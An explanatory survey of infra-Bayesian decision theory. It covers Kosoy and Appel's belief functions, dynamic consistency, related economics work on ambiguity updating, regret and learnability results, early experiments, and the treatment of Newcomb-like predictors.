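Kosoy and Appel take this map from policies to sets as basic, rather than the set of environments, because different sets of environments can produce the same map. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and one environment always returns outcome 0 while a second always returns outcome 1. Adding a third environment that returns whatever action the agent took does not change the map, because the third behaves like the first when the agent plays 0 and like the second when it plays 1.

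A belief function Θ assigns a set of a-measures over histories to each policy, including partial policies, which leave the agent's behaviour open after some histories. (The name has nothing to do with the belief functions of Dempster and Shafer.) To count as a hypothesis, Θ must meet conditions like those for infradistributions, and its sets for different policies must be consistent with one another. For example, a change to the policy in the distant future must have only a slight effect on what can happen now. Kosoy and Appel use this condition to prove that an optimal policy exists. They also normalize all the sets together, because rescaling each policy's set separately would change how the policies compare.

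To update Θ on an observed history, the agent keeps its policy fixed everywhere else. For each way the policy could continue from that history, the agent takes the set that Θ assigns to the combined policy, restricts each measure to the histories that begin with the observed one, and adds the utility from all other histories to b. It then shifts and scales the resulting sets by the same amounts for every continuation.

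### The Dynamic Consistency theorem

Let U be the agent's utility function, and let its policy consist of σ, what it does after a given history, and ρ, what it does everywhere else. Suppose the agent updates its belief Θ on that history using U and ρ, and that the update is defined. Then, for any other continuation σ′, the agent ranks σ and σ′ under the updated belief the same way it ranks the policies (ρ, σ) and (ρ, σ′) under Θ, including ties.

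The proof rests on one identity. Let V be the worst-case value of a policy before the update and V′ the value of a continuation after it. Then

$$V(\rho, \sigma) = c + P\,V'(\sigma).$$

The constant c is the value ρ guarantees if everything after the history is worth 0. The constant P is how much that value rises if everything after the history is worth 1 instead. Neither depends on σ, and P is positive, so V and V′ rank all continuations in the same order. In the coin example c is 0.25 and P is 0.5, so beforehand "tails" had a value of 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and "heads" had a value of 0.25.

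The agent keeps to its plan almost by construction, because the update scores each continuation by the value of the whole policy and then changes only the scale. A proof was needed to show that the update produces another hypothesis of the same kind, which the agent can update again. Updating on a history and then on what follows it gives the same belief as one update on the longer history.

The theorem holds the policy ρ fixed and doesn't make it a good one. The agent that says "heads" on tails is consistent afterwards, but its policy guarantees only 0.25 when another would have guaranteed 0.5.

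### The price of consistency

A Bayesian's posterior depends on its prior and its evidence, but an infra-Bayesian agent's updated belief also depends on its utility function and on what it would have done in histories that didn't occur. For example, two agents can start with the same belief about the coin game, both see heads, and end up with min(p + 0.5, q) and min(p, q + 0.5) because they would have answered differently on tails.

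The agent also needs information that is hard to get. To calculate b, it must know its full policy for every history that might have happened instead, though it can forget the details afterward. Kosoy and Appel treat knowledge of one's entire policy as part of a theoretical gold standard, which they say real agents don't meet.

The reader who proposed the 0.1 payoff questioned this standard, thinking that "heads" might be the better answer once the coin has landed heads, and saw no reason to defer to an earlier self. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same of Bayesians, whose priors are subjective too. She also argued that learning theory defines its guarantees relative to the prior, so an algorithm built to achieve them should stay consistent with it. But she allowed that an agent that has since run new computations may have good reason to trust its present reasoning over its past reasoning,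 and that its beliefs about the outside world may then change in ways this rule doesn't describe.

That seems a sound defence of using the update to prove guarantees. It gives less reason to think that someone who has just seen heads, and cares only about what happens next, is wrong to condition on it.

### Consistency by restricting the set

Economists had already found ways to make maxmin agents consistent. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2002), Epstein and Schneider still condition every distribution, but they restrict which credal sets are allowed. They fix in advance a tree of what the agent may learn and when. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution that combines one member's probabilities for the next step with any members' conditional probabilities after it, chosen separately for each result of that step. If the agent follows the maxmin rule at every point in the tree,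 its preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it conditions every distribution.

The coin example isn't rectangular. Making it rectangular requires adding the cases in which COPY holds on heads and REVERSE HEADS on tails, and vice versa, which in effect lets Murphy pick the environment after the toss. Always saying "tails" then guarantees only 0.25, the same as matching the coin. The conflict disappears because the agent no longer starts out preferring to say "tails" on heads.

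The advantage is that the update needs neither the agent's utility function nor its plan. But enlarging a set to make it rectangular can discard information the agent has. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Their agent puts the probability of red between 1/4 and 5/12, and will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow before betting on black or red. The smallest rectangular set that contains this belief allows the probability of black to be anything from 7/27 to 3/7, although the agent knows it is exactly 1/3.

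Rectangularity can also rule out learning. Suppose a coin has an unknown but fixed bias within some range. The smallest rectangular set that contains this hypothesis lets Murphy choose a new bias in the range before every toss, so past tosses carry no information about the next one. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that dynamic consistency may be limiting. Later work has looked for similar conditions under other decision rules. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) found one for a rule that doesn't consider only the worst case.

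### Consistency by depending on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff allow any credal set and change the update. In their urn, if yellow pays 0, a bet on black is worth 1/3 in the worst case and a bet on red 1/4, so the agent plans to bet on black. If yellow pays 1 whichever bet the agent makes, black is worth 7/12 and red 2/3, so it plans to bet on red. If the agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow and conditions every distribution in the set, the probability of black lies between 4/9 and 4/7. A bet on black is now worth 4/9 in the worst case and a bet on red 3/7, so the agent bets on black whatever yellow pays, which breaks its plan to bet on red when yellow pays 1.

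They have the agent condition only some of the distributions, chosen so that its plan stays optimal. If yellow pays 0, the agent may keep the distributions that make black at least as likely as red, and if yellow pays 1, those that make red at least as likely as black. The selection must also depend on the other available options. When they add a hedge that pays 19/36 on both black and red, the probability of black must be at least 19/36 in the first problem and at most 17/36 in the second, so no single updated set works for both problems. They prove that no update to a credal set can be consistent in general if it ignores which options were available.

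The infra-Bayesian formula handles the same urn without looking at the available options. Let p be the payoff on black and q the payoff on red. If yellow pays 0, the updated value is (4p + 3q)/7, and if yellow pays 1, it is (4p + 5q)/9. Each happens to be the expected value under a single distribution, and each supports the original plan, with or without the hedge. But if yellow pays 0.5, the result is

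$$\min(0.5p + 0.625q,\;\; 0.5p + 0.375q + 0.125),$$

which no credal set can produce. This fits another theorem of Hanany and Klibanoff. If the updated belief must always be a credal set, an agent can keep its best plan, but no rule preserves its ranking of all the available plans that agree about the cases that did not occur. Kosoy and Appel preserve the whole ranking by giving up the requirement that the updated belief be a credal set.

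### What was new in 2020

Their 2020 update formula uses a principle that, according to Hanany and Klibanoff, Mark Machina and David Schmeidler had already proposed in 1992. To rank two options after an event, an agent should compare plans that differ only in their payoffs if the event occurs and match the original plan everywhere else. In 1993, Gilboa and Schmeidler studied a related family of rules, which Pires summarizes. These rules use one fixed act for the cases that did not occur, whatever the agent had planned. If that act gives the best possible prize, the rule corresponds, for the preferences they studied, to keeping only the distributions that gave the event its highest probability.

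Hanany and Klibanoff had already shown how to update maxmin preferences consistently on any event to which all the distributions give a positive probability, and their *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2009) extended the approach to ambiguity-averse preferences in general.

Kosoy and Appel applied the older comparison to a class of beliefs that is closed under such updates, and described those beliefs explicitly as sets of a-measures. They added a counterpart of Bayes' theorem for priors over these beliefs, and belief functions for agents whose actions affect what they observe. Kosoy has since described their contribution more modestly, as combining Knightian uncertainty with the theory of reinforcement learning. Given the earlier work in economics, this description is more accurate.

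## What such an agent can learn, and how it handles predictors

An agent can keep to its plan and still have a bad plan. To say when an infra-Bayesian agent learns a good one, Kosoy and Appel adapted the standard definition from learning theory. Suppose the agent gets a reward r_n between 0 and 1 in each round n, and its utility is the discounted average

$$U_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n r_n.$$

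The discount factor γ is below 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more the distant future counts. An agent with discount factor γ in effect plans for about 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Write V(π, Θ) for the worst-case value of policy π under hypothesis Θ. The regret of π on Θ is

$$R(\pi,\Theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\Theta) - V(\pi,\Theta).$$

A class of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, has regret that goes to 0 on every hypothesis in the class as γ goes to 1. The policy may depend on γ but not on which hypothesis is true, so the agent has to find out what it needs to know, and its loss from doing so must become negligible over a long life.

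Some classes of hypotheses are not learnable. Suppose that under one hypothesis, taking action X first gives a reward of 1 forever and taking action Y first gives 0 forever, and that a second hypothesis reverses these rewards. No policy does well under both. Irreversible mistakes of this kind, called traps, are also an open problem in ordinary learning theory, and infra-Bayesianism is not intended to solve that problem.

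Bandit problems whose hypotheses are credal sets are learnable. Each hypothesis assigns every action a credal set of distributions over observations, and Murphy picks a distribution from that set in each round. The agent can play whichever action has the best average reward so far and try the others less and less often. Murphy can make a poor action look good for a while, but only by giving good rewards for it. Once that action's average drops below what the best action guarantees, the agent switches.

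The main learning result of 2020 is that if a countable class of hypotheses is learnable, then any family of policies that is optimal for a mixture giving every hypothesis positive prior weight learns the class. The proof uses the prior-weighted average of the regrets. The best attainable value under each hypothesis is fixed, so the optimal policy for the mixture also minimizes this average. Because the class is learnable, the average goes to 0 for some family of policies, so it also goes to 0 for the optimal family. The regret on a hypothesis with prior weight ζ is at most the average divided by ζ, so it goes to 0 too.

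The theorem assumes learnability. It gives no rate, and the last bound is a million times looser for a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million. It also doesn't provide an algorithm, and finding the optimal policy is usually intractable.

### What the guarantee means when the true environment is missing

Suppose the agent has learned its class of hypotheses, and the true environment is not one of them but satisfies some of them. For each hypothesis that holds, the agent eventually does at least about as well as anyone could guarantee from that hypothesis alone. Several partial hypotheses can hold at once, and the strongest of their guarantees then applies.

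This rules out the 010101 policy even when seeing a 1 lowers utility ten times as much as playing Y, where complete ignorance about the observations failed to do so. If the class also includes the partial hypothesis that every odd-numbered observation is 0, the worst Murphy can do is make all the other observations 1, which produces exactly 010101…. Murphy can then trigger the flaw without choosing less harmful observations, so the policy has high regret under this hypothesis, and a learner with low regret on the class cannot follow it.

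The partial hypothesis can even be a rough fit. David Matolcsi, who had studied the theory with Kosoy as his mentor, showed this in 2023 with a policy that plays Y as long as the 1s fall exactly on the square-free positions. No hypothesis with finitely many states generates that sequence, but a simple one requires a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9. Each play of Y loses the agent 1 unit. The hypothesis leaves two thirds of all positions free, and if Murphy puts a 1 in every one of them, the agent loses about 6.67 units per round. About 61% of positions are square-free, so the 1s in the square-free sequence lose the agent only 6.08, but that sequence also makes the policy play Y, which brings the total to 7.08. Murphy therefore chooses the square-free sequence, and the policy's regret is at least 0.41 per round.

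### The hot stove

Matolcsi nevertheless judged the general guarantees to be weak. A bound on worst-case value barely constrains an agent when things go better than the worst case. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. Its hypotheses guarantee it a utility of 0.5 a day if it stays away from the stove, and a burn lowers its utility by 0.2. Then a run of good weather that none of its hypotheses predicts raises its daily utility to 0.8. The agent could now burn its hand every day and still get 0.6, which its regret bound permits even though the weather has nothing to do with the stove.

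One proposed remedy was to add hypotheses that limit the average harm done by the rest of the world. Matolcsi objected that this requires specifying a period for the average. A rule such as "at least 35 good observations in every 100" fails in a world where runs of good and bad observations keep getting longer. An average over the agent's whole life would have to depend on the discount factor γ, and hypotheses that depend on γ can make a class unlearnable. Under one such hypothesis, the stove burns the agent 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and afterwards turns things to gold. The agent could test this only by spending about half its life touching stoves.

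Kosoy granted that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove. But the natural algorithms that achieve such bounds pick a still-plausible hypothesis and follow its best policy for a while, so they would touch the stove only if doing so were part of the best policy for some plausible hypothesis. She also looked for a stronger requirement that would rule this out, but ran into difficulties. With a rich enough prior, there is always some hypothesis under which touching the stove improves the weather, so she tentatively concluded that the agent may have to try it from time to time. Matolcsi still found it strange that a change in the weather could cancel a guarantee about the stove, though he accepted that this might be unavoidable.

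The two agree about what the theory proves. Kosoy's defence rests on how particular algorithms would behave, which makes it important to have some.

### Rates and algorithms

Kosoy took the first step in 2024 by proving that, in bandit problems with credal sets, an agent can keep its regret growing only about as fast as √T over T rounds for a large class of hypotheses defined by linear constraints. Regret here is the total shortfall from T times the best guaranteed reward per round, so at this rate the average shortfall per round shrinks about as fast as 1/√T.

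*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended this to a general setting. In each round, the agent takes an action and sees an observation, which together determine its reward. A hypothesis assigns each action a credal set over observations, and nature may choose any distribution from that set, even in response to the agent's past actions. An "action" can be a whole policy for an episode of many steps, so the setting includes episodic reinforcement learning.

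Their algorithm forecasts the observations and then chooses actions that should either yield a good reward or help to tell the hypotheses apart. The forecasts come from an imaginary betting market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 work on prediction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the forecast strays from it. These bettors are not enough, because a forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. If the hypothesis says that an action yields at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with it even when the action really yields 0.8. The market therefore also has a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the forecast overestimates rewards. Since the bettors cannot profit as a group, none of them can gain indefinitely, which limits both kinds of error.

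For the linear bandits of the 2024 paper, the new bound grows in proportion to the dimension Z of the hypothesis class, where the old one grew with Z². For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, the regret after T episodes is at most about

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was about $H^2 (SA)^{1/3} T^{2/3}$, with one of its two factors of H due to a different limit on the total reward. The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with the number of states. If we set that factor of H aside and ignore constants and logarithms, it becomes the better of the two only after about S⁷A episodes, which is 20 million for ten states and two actions.

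Appel and Kosoy also proved lower bounds. These don't match the upper bounds, but if good forecasts are available, the two together determine which classes allow regret to grow as T raised to a power less than 1. The algorithm is not computationally efficient.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case where the learner runs in polynomial time. Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that the action and the average outcome must satisfy. The set of outcomes that satisfy the equations must not be tangent, or nearly tangent, to the ball of outcomes. Murphy may choose any distribution whose average satisfies the equations. The learner's regret is about √T. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case with the same lower bound, so no learner can improve on this rate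 by more than logarithmic factors.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid that summarizes the combinations of action and average outcome it has seen. It picks the action that looks best on an optimistic reading and repeats it until the average outcome departs too far from the ellipsoid. It then enlarges the ellipsoid to include the new result, which it does only about log T times. The learner may never discover the full equations, but it doesn't need to know about outcomes that Murphy never uses. A simpler version with blocks of fixed length has regret of about $T^{2/3}$. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from the two researchers' notes, improved this to √T.

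Small generalizations make the problem NP-hard. It becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, if the actions form a general polytope, or if the equations have a slightly richer form. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding that action is easy but learning is still hard. An efficient algorithm with a nearly optimal rate now exists for a narrow class of problems, but not yet for environments with hidden states.

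### A first working agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) programmed an agent that stores its belief as a finite list of a-measures and applies the 2020 update. It handles only stateless problems, in which every round presents the same choice. With a single a-measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test bandits.

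In one experiment, the agent knows only that arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities may change every round. It always pulls arm 2, which pays with a probability of at least 0.4. In the worst case, it did better than Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. As Aryal and colleagues point out, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have pulled arm 2. The experiment therefore shows the danger of a bad prior more than an advantage over Bayesians in general.

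A second experiment tests learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of paying −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents assign a probability to it. The Bayesian agents either choose the arm with the highest expected payoff (greedy) or use Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the current beliefs and acts on it.

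| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 0% |
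| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than Bayesians with a badly wrong prior and no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right one. When nearly all worlds are safe, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian, because guarding against the trap means giving up the better arm. The experiment measures regret against someone who knows the true world, a stricter standard than the worst-case value of a hypothesis. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the agent doesn't yet show the kind of learning the theorems describe.

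### Predictors and an imaginary reward

So far Murphy has used its knowledge of the agent's policy only to harm the agent, but that knowledge also lets the theory represent a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a visible box containing $1. A predictor has already put $10 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

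Kosoy and Appel represent this by a set of ordinary environments, each with a fixed prediction built in. Here there are two, one with a full box and one with an empty box. This set alone gives the wrong answer, because Murphy would always choose the empty box, and taking both boxes would then be better by $1. So they add a rule that if the agent ever acts against the built-in prediction, the history ends in "Nirvana", an imaginary state with infinite reward. Murphy minimizes the agent's reward, so he avoids any environment in which the prediction might prove false. He therefore has to choose the full box if the agent takes only the opaque box, which gives the agent $10, and the empty box if the agent takes both, which gives it $1.

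### When the predictor never errs

This method needs a false prediction to have some chance of being exposed. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent sees the contents of both boxes before it chooses. One always holds $1. Omega puts $100 in the other if it predicts that the agent, on seeing that box full, would take it alone. Compare two policies:

- Policy A takes only the large box if it is full, and both boxes if it is empty.
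- Policy B always takes both.

Suppose first that Omega fills or empties the box wrongly 1% of the time. If Murphy gave policy A the environment where Omega predicts "always takes both", the box would be empty 99% of the time, but in the other 1% the agent would see it full, take it alone and reach Nirvana. A 1% chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so Murphy has to choose the environment where Omega predicts policy A correctly. Policy A is then worth 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1 = $99.01. Policy B is worth 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $101 = $2, so the agent chooses A.

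If Omega is perfect, Murphy can give policy A the environment in which Omega predicts "always takes both" and the box is certain to be empty. The agent sees an empty box, takes both as predicted, and gets $1. It would have disproved the prediction if it had seen a full box, but it never sees one. Both policies are now worth $1, so the agent has no reason to prefer A.

The problem as stated is not pseudocausal. A hypothesis is pseudocausal if the outcomes it allows for a policy don't depend on what the policy would do in situations of probability zero. If the box is certain to be empty, policies A and B behave identically, so a pseudocausal hypothesis that allows "empty box, takes both" for B must also allow it for A. But a perfect Omega would never leave the box empty for A.

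Perfect prediction does no harm in the original Newcomb's problem, where any choice the agent makes confirms or refutes the prediction. It also does no harm when the agent avoids a bad situation by being willing to accept a loss in it. For example, suppose a perfect predictor threatens only people who would give in. If Murphy wrongly predicts that the agent will give in, the agent receives the threat and refuses, which refutes the prediction. Perfect prediction causes a problem when the agent must give something up in a good situation to make that situation possible, because a false prediction then keeps the agent out of the situation where it could refute the prediction.

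One way to recover the right answer is to assign the full box an infinitesimal probability, which is enough for Murphy to avoid it. Another is to drop the underlying environments and define a belief function directly by the outcomes each policy can lead to.

### The Maximin UDT theorem

The belief-function approach works for a very wide range of problems. Updateless decision theory (UDT) tells an agent to choose the whole policy that looks best before it has observed anything, taking into account how predictors respond to that policy. Let S be a set of environments whose behaviour may depend on the agent's entire policy. The Maximin UDT theorem states that there is always a belief function Θ for which

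$$\arg\max_\pi \; \inf_{e \in S} E_{\pi,e}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_\pi \; E_{\Theta(\pi)}[U]$$

for every utility function U. The infra-Bayesian agent thus picks exactly the policies with the best worst case over S. If S contains a single environment, these are the policies that UDT recommends.

As with belief functions in general, changes to what the policy does in the distant future must have only a slight effect now, and here the same standard must apply to all of S. An Omega that looks at the agent's next 100 choices meets this condition, but one that fills the box only if the agent will take one box forever does not, because a change in the millionth round would alter what happens today.

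The theorem also assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel acknowledged in 2020 that learning that hypothesis would be the more interesting test.

### Does the trick explain anything?

One critic objected that attaching an infinite reward, Nirvana, to the cases Murphy is supposed to ignore is no different from crossing those cases out by hand. The critic would have been more impressed if the infinite reward had arisen naturally, and took the failure with a perfect Omega as a sign that the method doesn't solve the underlying problem.

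Kosoy replied that later versions of the formalism don't need Nirvana, because an environment can assign no probability to any continuation once the agent contradicts the prediction. Appel also found a more natural origin for Nirvana. If a hypothesis describes the whole world, including what the agent does, the most obvious way to turn it into a hypothesis about the consequences of each policy produces an imaginary state of maximum utility.

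Kosoy mainly answered that the objection applies the wrong test, because anyone can write down the right answer to a single puzzle, but an agent has to learn what kind of situation it is in. She said that ordinary reinforcement learners converge to the best reward in the original Newcomb's problem if they face it repeatedly, but fail in some other repeated games with predictors. An infra-Bayesian learner provably converges to the best reward in all such games that are pseudocausal. This reply is strong at the level of definitions, but "infra-Bayesian learner" here means any agent with low regret, and she conceded that nobody had yet found an algorithm with a good bound for the general case.

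Experiments have not tested the claim either. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that chooses correctly in Newcomb's problem with payoffs of $10 and $1, taking one box when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time and both boxes when the predictor is less accurate. But they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

Kosoy doubted that a learner should be expected to succeed against a perfect Omega. The right policy depends on what the agent would do after an observation that its hypothesis rules out, but a learner that sees such an observation ought to discard the hypothesis and rely on its others. She therefore proposed that only pseudocausal problems count as fair tests, and suspected, but had not proved, that success on all the others is impossible. The critic still expected a good learner to solve those other problems. Kosoy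 then qualified her answer for infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later variant in which hypotheses describe the world from no particular agent's point of view. An infra-Bayesian physicalist agent would take one box in a straightforward repeated version of Transparent Newcomb, even with a perfect Omega, but would depart from UDT in more complicated problems.
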